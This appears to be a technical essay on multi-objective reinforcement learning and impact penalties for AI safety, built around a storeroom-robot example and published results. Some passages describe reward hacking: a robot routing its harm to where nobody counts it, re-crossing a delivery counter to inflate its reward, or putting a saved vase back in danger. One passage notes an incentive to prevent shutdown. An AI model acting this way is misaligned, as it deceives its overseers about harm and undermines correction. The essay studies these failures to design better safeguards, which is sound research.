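With weights, limits or rankings, the owner has to state a preference before training starts. In the storeroom, the owner has to decide how heavily to penalize breakages, or how many to tolerate, without knowing what each plan would deliver. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent instead receives reward and harm as two separate numbers at every step, training produces a set of policies, and a person picks one after seeing what each achieves.

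An owner whose priorities change can pick another policy from the set without retraining the robot. Li and colleagues point out that the set also doesn't depend on units, since counting boxes by the dozen doesn't change which policies dominate which.

### Two kinds of coverage set

A coverage set contains a best policy for every preference in some class, so its size depends on the class. If the owner's λ is known to be between 1.5 and 3, Careful alone is enough. A convex coverage set has a best policy for every weighted sum, and in the storeroom it consists of Idle, Careful and Hasty. A Pareto coverage set has a best policy for every preference that favours more reward and less harm, including those that no weighted sum expresses, so it must also contain Brisk.

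The smaller set of Idle, Careful and Hasty is enough for an owner who cares only about expected totals and lets the robot randomize, because a mixture of Careful and Hasty dominates Brisk. An owner who must have one fixed plan needs the larger set, because the smaller one omits Brisk and the owner would not learn that a plan with four breakages exists.

Optimistic linear support, which Li and colleagues use for comparison, computes a convex coverage set by always trying the weight at which a missing policy could improve the set most. In the storeroom it would begin with Hasty, at λ = 0, and Idle, at a very high λ. These two tie at λ = 1.67, where both score 0. Solving the problem at that weight gives Careful, which scores 2.33. Careful ties with Hasty at λ = 1.2 and with Idle at λ = 4, and solving at those two weights finds no better policy.

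The search can stop there, after five solutions. The best achievable score is a convex function of λ. Between two neighbouring ties, the best score among the known plans is a straight line. A convex function that meets a straight line at both ends cannot rise above it in between, so trying more weights would not find another plan.

### Tracing the whole frontier exactly

Each solution in that search requires training or planning from scratch. The algorithm of Li and colleagues solves a single-score problem only once and then walks along the frontier. It relies on the fact that neighbouring corners almost always belong to deterministic policies that differ in one state. The steps are:

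1. Pick any positive weights, find the best deterministic policy for them, and put it in a queue.
2. Take a policy from the queue. List every deterministic policy that differs from it in one state, and calculate the list's returns.
3. Discard the policies on the list that another one dominates.
4. Build the convex hull of the remaining points and the current policy. Keep the faces that meet at the current policy.
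5. Keep a face as part of the frontier if some line or plane that touches the hull there corresponds to strictly positive weights. If a face fails, test its edges in the same way. Add the corners of every accepted face or edge to the queue, unless they have been there before.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.

In the two-state example of Lu, Herman and Yu, where randomizing removed a gap, the deterministic policies score (4, 8.5), (6.5, 8), (10, 2.5) and (12.5, 2), and higher is better on both objectives. With weights of 1 and 2, the weighted sums are 21, 22.5, 15 and 16.5, so the walk starts at (6.5, 8). Changing the action in one state leads to (12.5, 2), along an edge that corresponds to equal weights. Changing it in the other leads to (4, 8.5), along an edge that corresponds to weights of 1 and 5. Both pairs of weights are positive, so both edges are on the frontier and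 both policies join the queue. From either policy, the only new neighbour is (10, 2.5), and the edges to it are rejected because they face towards lower scores. The queue is then empty, and the frontier consists of the two accepted edges.

With only four policies, the algorithm saves no computation. The largest problems Li and colleagues tested it on had eight states and seven actions, which gives about 5.8 million deterministic policies, but each policy has only 48 neighbours. In tests with three objectives, the algorithm found every face of the true frontier. The running time of a method that started from all the deterministic policies grew exponentially with the number of actions.

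Step 5 matters once a designer measures two kinds of harm, because with reward that makes three objectives. Joining neighbouring corners gives the frontier when there are two objectives, but with three, a corner may share only a single edge with the frontier while all the flat faces around it are dominated. A list of the best deterministic policies therefore doesn't show which mixtures of them are Pareto-optimal.

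The algorithm needs the exact transition probabilities and rewards, which designers rarely have outside small models. Li and colleagues leave open how errors in these values would distort the result. The algorithm also traces the frontier of randomized policies, so a plan like Brisk never appears in its output.

### One network for every preference

Large problems require approximation, and many recent methods train one neural network that takes the weights as an additional input. Each training episode uses new random weights, so the network learns how to behave under all of them. After training, a person can change the trade-off with a slider. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) built such an interface for simulated robots in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*.

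Using a single network for all trade-offs saves a lot of memory. For a four-legged robot with two objectives, Ambadkar and colleagues' network has 23,314 parameters, while a rival method that stores a separate network for each trade-off needed about 3.8 million. But a single network may behave the same way whatever weights the objectives are given. Ambadkar and colleagues therefore penalize it unless its action probabilities for two weightings differ in proportion to the distance between the weightings. On a simulated humanoid that trades speed against energy, removing this penalty left only one trade-off and reduced the hypervolume from 376,000 to 232,000.

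Ambadkar and colleagues' other change is to PPO, the training algorithm. PPO makes an action more likely if it did better than expected and less likely if it did worse, but stops once the action's probability has changed by more than a set proportion, here 20%. Most methods add up the objectives and then apply this cut-off to the sum, whereas Ambadkar and colleagues apply it to each objective separately and then add up the results. On the humanoid, adding up the objectives first gave a hypervolume of 1.50 and again only one trade-off.

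They attribute the gain to keeping a signal that is lost in a sum. Suppose an action does 1 better than expected on reward and 0.9 worse on safety. With weights of 0.5 each, the sum is +0.05, and PPO ignores this sample if the action's probability has already risen by more than 20%. If the cut-off is applied to each signal separately, PPO ignores only the reward signal, and the safety signal pushes the probability back down.

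The explanation is incomplete. If the weighted sum is the goal, a sum near zero is the correct signal, because the two objectives almost cancel at those weights. Separate cut-offs seem to help by resisting large moves in either direction, since when an action's probability has dropped too far, whichever objective favours the action pushes it back up.

With the full training budget, the method reached a hypervolume of 4.03 on the humanoid, compared with 2.08 for the best competing method. All methods were trained for the same number of steps, but Ambadkar and colleagues say that two of the competing papers had used six to eight times as many steps as they reported. Those two methods might do better with the longer training they were designed for.

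The network still cannot reach trade-offs outside the convex coverage set. Ambadkar and colleagues acknowledge that their method would find only the two extreme trade-offs on the original Deep Sea Treasure map.

### Scoring a plan by its largest shortfall

To find unsupported policies, the designer has to replace the weighted sum with a different score. One choice is the Tchebycheff (or Chebyshev) rule that Qiu and colleagues recommend, which looks for the plan whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point is smallest. In the storeroom the ideal is no breakages and ten boxes, and with equal weights of 1 the scores are:

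| Plan | Breakages above the ideal | Boxes below the ideal | Chebyshev score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Careful | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Brisk | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Clumsy | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Hasty | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Brisk has the lowest Chebyshev score. Options with equal scores lie on a right-angled corner instead of a straight line, so the corner can reach points in a dent that a straight line would miss.

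Other weights select the other Pareto-optimal plans. If the weight on breakages stays at 1 and the weight on missing boxes is w, the robot chooses Idle when w is below 0.1, Careful between 0.1 and 2/3, Brisk between 2/3 and 1.5, and Hasty above 1.5.

The same approach works for any Pareto-optimal option that falls short of the ideal on every objective. If each objective's weight is 1 divided by the option's shortfall on that objective, the option scores exactly 1. An option with a score below 1 would have a smaller shortfall on every objective, which is impossible because the first option is Pareto-optimal. The argument holds for a Pareto front of any shape. Qiu and colleagues state the result for both deterministic and randomized policies.

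However, a dominated option can tie for the best score. Suppose the robot had a plan that breaks four items, like Brisk, but delivers five boxes instead of six. At w = 0.7 both plans score 4, because the breakages are the larger term and the missing box doesn't count. A smoothed score breaks such ties. If x and y are the two weighted shortfalls, it is

μ ln(e^(x/μ) + e^(y/μ)),

where μ is a positive constant. Every improvement now lowers the score. A small μ gives almost exactly the larger of x and y, while a large μ makes the score behave like their average, which is a weighted sum again. With equal weights, Brisk remains the best plan only while μ is below about 4.2. Above that, Hasty has the lower score, so too much smoothing brings back the original gap.

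The ideal point may also be unknown during training, if nobody has yet found that ten boxes are possible. If the robot hasn't discovered Hasty and takes six boxes as the ideal, Careful scores 2 and Brisk scores 4, so equal weights select Careful. The meaning of the weights changes when the robot finds a better extreme.

### Transforming the penalty

A designer can also keep the weighted sum but transform the harm first. The earlier score that favoured Brisk, R − 0.03H³, does this by cubing the harm. If we plot reward against H³ instead of H, Careful is at 1, Brisk at 64 and Hasty at 216. The line from Careful to Hasty has a height of 5.8 at Brisk's position. Brisk's six boxes put it just above the line, so some weight selects it. Squaring the harm would not have been enough, because the plans would be at 1, 16 and 36, and the line would be above Brisk, at a height of 6.6.

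The designer therefore has to choose both a suitable exponent and a multiplier, and even with the cube, only a narrow range of multipliers selects Brisk. The Chebyshev score is easier to tune here, since the highest value of w that selects Brisk is more than twice the lowest. But a transformed penalty is easier to justify when large amounts of harm are disproportionately bad, because the exponent then describes how the damage grows as well as helping to select a plan.

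### Why non-linear scores are harder to train

Most reinforcement learning depends on the Bellman recursion, which says that the value of a situation is the reward now plus the value of the next situation:

V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ E V(s′)].

The recursion lets an algorithm improve each decision separately, because past rewards and penalties add the same amount to every option and so cannot change which is best. It holds for the weighted sum r − λh but fails for a non-linear score of the totals.

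Suppose the storeroom's owner applies the cubic penalty to a whole day. In the afternoon the robot can work gently, delivering two boxes and breaking nothing, or roughly, delivering five and breaking two items. If it broke nothing in the morning, rough work adds 5 − 0.03 × 2³ = 4.76 to the day's score, and gentle work adds only 2. If it broke five items in the morning, the two extra breakages raise the penalty by 0.03 × (7³ − 5³) = 6.54. Rough work then lowers the score by 1.54, so gentle work is better. A robot that observes only its position and the remaining boxes cannot tell how many items it broke in the morning.

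The designer can repair the recursion by adding the harm so far, H, to the state. A step that breaks h more items then receives a penalty of 0.03[(H + h)³ − H³]. Over the day, these penalties add up to 0.03 times the cube of the total harm, so the robot faces an ordinary problem with one reward per step. However, if the robot can break up to 20 items, the problem has 21 times as many states. The Chebyshev score also requires the state to include the number of boxes delivered, which raises the factor to 231 if the robot can deliver up to ten.

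This repair suits an owner who judges each run separately. If the owner applies the score to expected totals, a record of one run isn't enough, because it doesn't show what would have happened in other runs. Thresholded methods failed on Space Traders for the same reason.

Qiu and colleagues handle expected totals differently. The largest of several shortfalls equals their highest possible weighted average. The algorithm therefore alternates between improving the policy for the current weights and moving weight towards the objective furthest behind. Each policy step again optimizes a weighted sum, much as with a Lagrange multiplier. With equal Chebyshev weights, the best randomized policy in the storeroom uses Hasty 45% of the time and Careful 55%. Both expected shortfalls are then about 3.3, lower than Brisk's 4.

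A second version of their algorithm explores the environment once without using any preference weights, then uses the stored data to calculate a policy for each set of weights chosen afterwards. It needs roughly four times as much exploration to halve the error, but no further exploration for new weights.

### Non-linear scores in practice

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphAllocBench*, tested preference-conditioned agents on a simulated city that has to divide resources among competing demands, and designed some of the problems to have dented or broken frontiers. Their agent uses PPO with the smoothed Chebyshev score, taking the best value seen so far on each objective as the ideal. They report that this score handled strongly dented frontiers best among the alternatives they tried, but they give no figures for that comparison.

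The table shows hypervolume as a share of the best possible, averaged over five training runs. Pareto Set Learning is a rival method that also uses one preference-conditioned model.

| Problem | Smoothed Chebyshev with PPO | Pareto Set Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth frontier, two objectives | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Oscillating rewards, two objectives | 0.696 | 0.887 |
| Dented frontier, sparse rewards, two objectives | 0.282 | 0.211 |
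| Dented frontier, sparse rewards, five objectives | 0.295 | 0.197 |

Even if a score can represent every trade-off in theory, training may not find them all. The Chebyshev agent came first on both problems with dented Pareto fronts, but it covered less than a third of what was possible. Its lead on the two-objective problem could easily be due to chance, because the standard deviation between runs was 0.213. Pareto Set Learning had the highest hypervolume on ten of the sixteen problems where the researchers knew the best possible value.

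One failure involved objectives that give no reward until the city has produced more than five units of something. The agent often produced a few units and stopped, which used up resources without earning any reward. On the dented problem with two objectives, about 46% of the results the agent returned were dominated by its other results. A person who moved the slider would often have received a policy that was worse on every count than the policy at another position.

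Jiang and colleagues also measured whether putting more weight on an objective leads to more of it, using an ordering score between 0 and 1. On a problem with 100 resources and 100 demands, a graph-based network had about four times the hypervolume of a standard one (14.2 million against 3.6 million) but a lower ordering score (0.67 against 0.86). For a safety objective, the ordering score may matter more, because an owner who raises the weight on avoiding harm needs harm to fall, even if the range of trade-offs is narrower.

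These experiments avoid the difficulty with the Bellman recursion because the agent's score after each step depends on what the city currently produces, and the agent observes the current allocation of resources. The non-linear score therefore applies to the present situation rather than a running total, so the agent needs no extra memory. Breakages that build up over a day would be harder to handle, because the score would depend on their running total.

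Ambadkar and colleagues had less success when they put non-linear rules inside PPO itself. They tried four:

- a smooth maximum over the objectives' training signals;
- an extra signal pulling the agent towards good results found earlier;
- weights that rise as an objective approaches its worst value;
- a hybrid that is non-linear only where PPO's cut-off is inactive.

All four rules made training unstable or lowered performance, though the paper gives no figures. Ambadkar and colleagues attribute this to the cut-off, which limits how far an action's probability may move but not how much a changing non-linear rule amplifies the signal. For instance, the third rule divides by an estimated margin, so if the true margin is 0.2 and the estimate is 0.1, the weight doubles.

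This is weak evidence against Chebyshev scores, which were not among the four. The smooth maximum, as Jiang and colleagues define it, differs from a Chebyshev score because it gives the most weight to the objective with the largest training gain, whereas a Chebyshev score gives the most weight to the one furthest behind. They also applied their score to the reward before passing it to PPO, so PPO still trained on one ordinary reward.

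### Whether changing the weights reaches unsupported points

A popular alternative for language models is to keep the weighted sum but change its weights during training. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) claim in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* that this can approximate trade-offs that fixed weights cannot reach. They proposed two methods for changing the weights and trained models to solve mathematics problems correctly, briefly and clearly.

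The first method multiplies an ordinary weighted sum by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The factor is larger if the latest version of the model has enlarged the frontier found so far. It multiplies every objective equally. Doubling R − λH gives 2R − 2λH, which has the same best plan, so this method cannot make an unsupported option optimal. With standard GRPO, the factor should hardly matter, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it.

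Lu and colleagues nevertheless report gains. With GRPO and weights that favour accuracy, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0% and average length fell from 701 to 619 tokens. They compared their method with fixed weights across three training algorithms and three sets of weights, and it had better averages on all three objectives in four of the nine comparisons. If their GRPO used the standard division, its gains are more likely due to chance than to the factor.

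Their second method does change the relative weights, shifting them towards objectives where further learning appears most useful. They report frontiers that dominate those of fixed-weight training. This result is useful, but it cannot show that the method reached unsupported points. With positive weights, any option that truly maximizes a weighted sum is Pareto-optimal, so nothing can dominate it. If the fixed-weight models were dominated, their training had not found the maximum. Changing the weights helped the optimizer, but it may not have made any unsupported points reachable.

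The gap may also not matter much for these models, because a language model chooses its words at random. If the model can represent every mixture of answers, the set of expected scores it can achieve is convex. Lu and colleagues argue that the relation between a model's parameters and its objectives is non-convex, but this can make training difficult without making the achievable set non-convex.

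In a problem with a dent, if the robot always switches to the best plan for the current λ, lowering λ from 2 to 1 takes it straight from Careful to Hasty, and no schedule of weights produces Brisk. On a smooth frontier with a dent, however, training can pass through unsupported points. In the cosine example of Ramirez and colleagues, training with λ = 0.75 eventually leads to one of the two ends, but a run that starts at x = 0.7 passes through every setting from there to π/2, all of them Pareto-optimal. A designer can keep some of those trade-offs by saving the model along the way, without changing the weight.

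The agent can stay at such a point only if the weight changes in response to the agent's current harm, as the damped multiplier does. The designer is then no longer maximizing a weighted sum.

### When one objective improves at another's expense

Training on several objectives can go wrong even when the shape of the Pareto front is not the obstacle. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) compared nine established ways of combining objectives, including a fixed weighted sum, Lagrange multipliers, the smoothed Chebyshev score and dynamic weighting. The task was again to solve mathematics problems correctly, briefly and clearly.

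On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, a small language model, eight of the nine methods made answers shorter and clearer while accuracy fell from its peak, and the ninth failed to learn. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with the same training procedure, only the fixed weighted sum showed this drop in accuracy, and seven methods improved all three objectives. The choice of model therefore mattered more than which of most of the scores was used. Among models with seven or eight billion parameters, accuracy fell on all except Qwen3-8B-Base. Lu and colleagues ran their main tests of dynamic weighting on a model of that family and size, so their results may not carry over to other models.

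Lu and Jiang explain the decline with a formula for a small training step. If s is the combined score and η the size of the step, the expected change in objective m is approximately

η Cov(r_m, s),

where r_m is the reward for that objective. The covariance is positive if answers with a high combined score also tend to do well on the objective.

Suppose a model gives two kinds of answer equally often. One is correct but long and unclear, and scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for both brevity and clarity. The other is wrong but short and clear, and scores 0 for accuracy and 1 for both brevity and clarity. With equal weights, the combined scores are 1/3 and 2/3. The covariance of accuracy with the combined score is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × (1/3 − 2/3), or about −0.08, so each step makes the model less accurate. A weight above one half on accuracy would reverse the sign. The covariance also depends on the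 answers the model currently gives, so an objective can improve early in training and decline later under the same weights.

The paper's own method, COVER, raises the weight on an objective only when a covariance of this kind falls below a target. On the mathematics test, final accuracy was 43.5% with COVER and 35.8% with a fixed weighted sum. Accuracy still ended 10 percentage points below its peak with COVER, compared with 15 for the weighted sum. A designer with a safety objective can measure the covariance during training and use it as a warning that safety is about to get worse, even while the combined score is still rising. The covariance predicts only the next step, not where training will end.

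### Multi-objective proposals for AI safety

In *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (2018), Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues proposed separate objectives as a way to make AI safer. They argued that ethical, legal and safety rules all require an agent to weigh considerations that may conflict, and that maximizing a single expected utility handles such decisions poorly. Their agent would instead keep a vector of utilities and choose its actions with a non-linear rule. Such a rule can, for instance, limit how much harm a reward can offset, however large the reward.

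Vamplew, Foale and colleagues applied this to low-impact agents in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (2021). Their agent has one objective for its task and another for its impact on the environment. A potential function assigns each state a number, and the impact signal at each step is the change in that number. Without discounting, the changes over a run add up to the difference between the last state's number and the first's. If a robot opens a door and later closes it, the two changes cancel, so the robot has a reason to undo its side effects. But a robot that blocks a fire exit for an hour and then clears it would also end with no recorded impact.

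They tried several non-linear rules for choosing actions, including thresholds on impact. In the experiments, noise in the value estimates could disrupt the agent's choices. Ding and colleagues later found the same sensitivity in Space Traders.

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2023) looked for a smoother rule in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*. A maximin rule cares only about the worst objective, as the Chebyshev score does, while a soft version gives the others some influence. Their most successful function transforms each objective's value x and adds up the results:

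ln(1 + x) if x is positive, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise.

Gains count for less and less as they grow, and losses count for more and more. On four test tasks from the work on low-impact agents, learners using this function learned faster than those using the thresholded method on three and performed as well after training. The function was also less sensitive to changes in the scale of the objectives.

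The choice still depends on scale, as the storeroom shows. If we enter the boxes as a gain and the breakages as a loss, Careful scores ln 5 + 1 − e, or about −0.11, so the robot chooses Idle, which scores 0. If we count breakages in pairs, it chooses Careful, and if in tens, Hasty. It doesn't choose Brisk whatever unit we use for breakages. A non-linear rule can reach unsupported plans only if its curvature suits the gap, and this function's curvature is based on a general idea of loss aversion, not on the trade-offs in a particular environment.

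## Testing each method when the reward and the penalty are themselves wrong

Weighted sums, harm limits, rankings and Chebyshev scores can each pick a different plan from the same list, but they all rely on the designer's measurements of reward and harm. When a measurement is wrong, choosing a different method sometimes limits the damage and sometimes makes no difference.

### A harm that nobody counts

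Suppose the storeroom robot finds a new plan, Diverted, which takes a shortcut through the workshop next door. It delivers nine boxes and breaks one item in the storeroom and eight in the workshop, where nobody counts breakages. Its measured harm is 1, the same as Careful's, but it actually breaks nine items, three more than Hasty.

Diverted scores 9 − λ on the weighted sum, five more than Careful at every λ. It beats Hasty when λ is above 0.2 and Idle when λ is below 9, so it is the best plan for every weight in between. Most of the other methods also choose it if the robot must choose a single plan.

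| Rule | Choice before | Choice with Diverted available | Items actually broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 0.1 | Hasty | Hasty | 6 |
| Weight of 2 | Careful | Diverted | 9 |
| Harm limit of 1 | Careful | Diverted | 9 |
| Harm limit of 4 | Brisk | Diverted | 9 |
| Harm first, with a slack of 1 | Careful | Diverted | 9 |
| Chebyshev score, equal weights | Brisk | Diverted | 9 |
| Harm first, no slack | Idle | Idle | 0 |

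Strict safety-first ranking avoids Diverted, but only by choosing Idle, which delivers nothing. A weight above 9 or a limit below 1 also leads to Idle. If a designer raises the weight from 0.1 to 0.3 to make the robot more careful, measured harm falls from 6 to 1, but actual breakages rise from 6 to 9.

On the measured numbers, Diverted dominates Careful, Brisk and Clumsy. The measured frontier now consists of Idle, Diverted and Hasty, and all three are supported, so a weighted sum can reach every option that a limit can. But if we count every breakage, Hasty dominates Diverted, because it delivers more boxes and breaks fewer items. The proof that a positive weight never selects a dominated option applies only to the quantities in the sum, so reaching more of the measured frontier does not correct errors in the measures. Computing all the trade-offs first doesn't correct them either, and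 the algorithm would discard Careful and Brisk before the owner saw them.

An optimizer under a penalty moves to the highest-reward plan that the penalty does not rule out. Here that is Diverted, which gives up only one of Hasty's ten boxes. If the owner starts counting breakages in the workshop, the robot may find a route through the yard. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that people stop patching an idea once they can't think of more reasons it is unsafe, which may be long before it is safe.

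Partial information can change the robot's choice sooner under a limit than under a weight. Suppose an inspector finds one in ten of the workshop breakages, which raises Diverted's measured harm to 1.8. A limit of 1 now excludes Diverted and selects Careful. With λ = 2, Diverted still scores 5.4 against Careful's 2, and the robot would switch only if the inspector found more than 31% of the workshop breakages. But the limit causes such an early switch only because it is set exactly at Careful's harm. With a limit of 4, the robot would switch only if the inspector found more than 37.5%, and it would switch to Brisk.

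### Design problems of impact penalties

A general impact penalty also covers harms that nobody listed, so it might well have counted the workshop breakages, but it introduces its own errors. In their 2021 review, Lindner and colleagues traced these errors to three choices: the baseline, the measure of deviation from it, and λ.

In one of Lindner and colleagues' examples, the penalty uses the wrong measure. The controller of a chemical plant is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of waste it releases, whether that waste is toxic or harmless, like oxygen. Suppose one reaction yields ten tonnes of product and two of toxic waste, while another yields nine tonnes of product and five of oxygen. The toxic reaction dominates the harmless one on these measures, just as Diverted dominates Careful. It scores higher at every positive weight, and any limit on waste that permits the harmless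 reaction also permits the toxic one. Lindner and colleagues conclude that tuning λ does not solve the problem, because a high weight shuts the plant down and a lower one risks a toxic release.

Valuing each kind of effect separately could fix this. It would also stop the penalty from discouraging beneficial effects, such as the controller happening to discover a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost. But somebody would have to specify those values for every situation, and they could be wrong in the same way as the original reward.

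Armstrong and Levinstein's probability-based measure has a different gap. It takes the largest change in the probability of any single combination of variables. Suppose that without the AI, the world would end up in one of a million equally likely combinations, and the AI moves it to one of a million others, also equally likely. Each combination's probability changes by only one in a million, so the penalty is tiny even though the world is certain to be different. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for softer versions of their measure, and one that added up all the changes would close this gap.

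A penalty that uses inaction as its baseline can lead to bad behavior even when the measure is accurate. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an unbroken vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. The agent can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. This plan earns the full reward with no measured harm, so it dominates leaving the vase somewhere safe, and even strict safety-first ranking selects it.

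The one-step comparison in attainable utility preservation removes the agent's incentive to undo the effects of its actions, but sometimes it ought to undo them. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again, in case the wind knocks over a vase inside. A one-step baseline that looks ahead to later effects penalizes the agent for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, even if it then closes the door. Another proposal returns to the original baseline and keeps rewarding the agent as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that this gives the agent a reason to prevent its own shutdown. The rewards may also be large enough for the agent to ignore side effects, and some tasks have no clear point of completion.

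Doing nothing can also be dangerous. An agent that takes over a moving car on a highway and then does nothing will probably crash. If that crash is the baseline, steering safely counts as impact. Strict ranking, which avoided Diverted, would minimize measured harm here by letting the car crash.

Impact penalties also work badly where small actions have large, unpredictable effects. Suppose any movement by the robot disturbs so many variables that it adds 100 to the measured harm of every plan except Idle. Hasty then scores 10 − 106λ and Careful 4 − 101λ. The robot uses Hasty when λ is below about 0.094 and Idle when it is higher, and no weight selects Careful. Lindner and colleagues describe the same all-or-nothing behaviour and point out that it is worse for agents that better predict the consequences of their actions. Armstrong and Levinstein also fear that no weight may be safe, since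 even the news that an AI had done something could affect economic policy and the future of AI. In the storeroom, a limit between 101 and 104 would still select Careful, but the designer would have to know about the extra 100 to set it there.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest getting useful work from a low-impact AI by exempting the effects that the designer wants from the penalty. For instance, the penalty could exclude the content of the AI's messages but cover everything else. This leaves a deliberate gap in the harm measure, and they acknowledge that the message itself can still be very dangerous.

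In another of their schemes, two AIs aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. Each calculates one of the two coordinates and judges its impact as if the other AI were switched off. A laser with only one correct coordinate misses, so each AI judges its own answer to be low-impact, but together they deflect the asteroid. The scheme fails if either AI can observe that the other is running. Agents that each stay within their limit can also have a large combined impact by accident. For example, ten storeroom robots, each limited to one breakage, can break ten items between them.

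Lindner and colleagues also suggest that the agent ask the designer for feedback when the penalty is high. This could help when the measure exaggerates harm, as it does for a robot whose every movement counts as a large impact. It would not help in Diverted, because the measured harm there is too low to prompt the agent to ask.

### When the attainable reward grows

Take Diverted off the list again, and suppose Hasty's reward rises from 10 to 40 while every other number stays the same.

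| Rule | Hasty earns 10 | Hasty earns 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of 2 | Careful | Hasty |
| Harm limit of 1 | Careful | Careful |
| Harm limit of 4 | Brisk | Brisk |
| Harm first, with a slack of 1 | Careful | Careful |
| Reward first, with a slack of 4 | Brisk | Hasty |
| Chebyshev score, equal weights | Brisk | Hasty |

Unlike Diverted, this change doesn't alter any dominance relations, so the result depends on the method. Rules that restrict harm directly give the same result as before, while those that weigh harm against reward, or start from the best reward, switch to Hasty.

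Raising the weight doesn't make Careful optimal again. Hasty beats it for weights below 7.2, and Idle beats it for weights above 4, so Careful has become unsupported. As the weight rises past about 6.7, the robot switches from Hasty, with six breakages, to Idle, with no deliveries.

A harm limit of 1 still selects Careful if it applies to every run. If it applies to expected harm and the robot may randomize, the robot can choose Hasty with probability 1/6 and Idle otherwise. Its expected harm is then 1 and its expected reward is about 6.7, compared with 4 for Careful.

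Switching to Hasty is the right choice if the 40 boxes are real and the owner regards one breakage as equal to two boxes. In that case, the limit is too strict. The switch is a mistake if the designer chose λ = 2 only because it produced Careful, or if the extra reward is false, for example because the robot has learned to carry the same boxes past the counter several times.

A designer can guard against such surprises by capping the reward. If deliveries beyond the fourth earn nothing, Careful scores 4 − λ, Brisk 4 − 4λ and Hasty 4 − 6λ, however many boxes Hasty delivers. Careful is then the best plan for any λ between 0 and 4. Armstrong and Levinstein cap their task score for this reason, and want a score close to the cap to be fairly easy to reach.

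The cap also limits the harm that the robot will accept. Since Idle scores 0, the robot never chooses a plan whose penalty exceeds its reward. With a cap of M, the harm is therefore at most M/λ, which is two breakages for λ = 2 and M = 4. Without a cap, the limit is 5 breakages when the best reward is 10, and 20 when it is 40.

Armstrong and Levinstein say that the penalty should have no upper bound. However, their probability measure is a difference between two probabilities, which can't exceed 1, so the penalty can't exceed λ. An AI that could earn more than λ at its task might then gain from even the most extreme impact. To prevent this, the cap on the task score has to be below λ.

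A cap of 4 gives up Brisk and Hasty even if the owner would have wanted them. A cap of 6 selects Brisk for weights below 2/3, which no weight on the uncapped reward can do, and Careful for weights between 2/3 and 4. If the designer sets the cap too high, at 20, Careful is best only for weights between 3.2 and 4. Capping also reduces the incentive to choose plans whose harm the penalty doesn't count. With a cap of 4, Diverted's nine boxes count as four, so it only ties with Careful. The optimizer might still return Diverted, but searching for such a plan would not improve its score.

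*Certifiable Safe RLHF* keeps a fixed weight but applies it only to expected cost above a threshold. In the storeroom, a threshold of 1 gives the score R − λ max(H − 1, 0). Careful then incurs no penalty, so a very high weight no longer pushes the robot towards Idle. Any weight above 1.2 selects Careful if Hasty's reward is 10, and any weight above 7.2 does if it is 40. The weight needed therefore grows with the attainable reward, as it does in the paper's guarantee, which requires a weight of at least the maximum reward divided by ε to keep the excess cost below ε. The paper reports using a fixed, moderate weight in practice, so a designer who relies on the guarantee should check that the weight is high enough.

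### Weight or limit when the value of harm is uncertain

Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) studies a similar choice, in which a regulator can control pollution by charging a price for it or by setting its quantity. If the regulator knows all the costs and benefits, both methods give the same result. Weitzman notes an exception, which is that without convexity there may be quantities that no price can produce. Brisk is unreachable for the same reason. When costs are uncertain, the regulator can fix the price and let the quantity vary, or fix the quantity and let the marginal cost vary.

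A weight is a price on harm, and a harm limit is a quantity. The following version for rewards and penalties is an adaptation made for this comparison and does not come from Weitzman. Suppose harm H earns a reward of

aH − cH²/2,

so the first unit adds about a, and each further unit adds c less than the one before. The actual damage, in the same units, is bH + dH²/2, where d measures how quickly further harm becomes worse. The slope a varies between situations with variance σ². The designer knows only its average, ā, but the agent observes a before it acts.

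The designer first finds the harm H* at which, on average, another unit adds as much reward as damage:

ā − cH* = b + dH*.

The designer then sets either a limit of H* or a weight of λ = ā − cH*. Suppose the limit always binds, meaning the agent would do more harm without it. Harm under the limit is then always H*. Under the weight, the agent stops where a − cH = λ, so harm is H* + (a − ā)/c.

This variation has a benefit and a cost. The agent does more harm when harm earns more, which adds σ²/c to the average reward. But because returns diminish and damage accelerates, variation in harm costs σ²(c + d)/(2c²) on average. The weight's advantage over the limit is the difference,

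σ²(c − d)/(2c²).

The weight is better if c exceeds d, and the limit is better if d exceeds c.

Now suppose that the true slope is always ā and the variation in a is error in the measured reward. The agent still does more harm when a is high, but the extra reward is imaginary. The benefit disappears and the cost remains, so the weight's advantage is

−σ²(c + d)/(2c²),

which is always negative. Weitzman's formula for costs and benefits that shift together gives the same result.

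Suppose c = 2 and b = 1, and a is 8 or 12 with equal probability, so that ā = 10 and σ² = 4. If d = 1, the designer chooses between a limit of 3 and a weight of 4. The weight gives a harm of 2 when a is 8 and 4 when a is 12. If d = 4, the designer chooses between a limit of 1.5 and a weight of 7. The table gives the average of reward minus damage.

| Source of the variation | d | With the weight | With the limit | Weight's advantage |
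|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real differences | 1 | 14 | 13.5 | 0.5 |
| Real differences | 4 | 5.75 | 6.75 | −1 |
| Error in the measured reward | 1 | 12 | 13.5 | −1.5 |
| Error in the measured reward | 4 | 3.75 | 6.75 | −3 |

If the variation is partly real and partly error, and the two parts are independent, the advantages for each part can be added together. With c = 2 and d = 1, the weight is better than the limit only if the variance of the error is less than a third of the real variance. A designer who doubts the reward function should therefore favour a limit even when damage rises gently.

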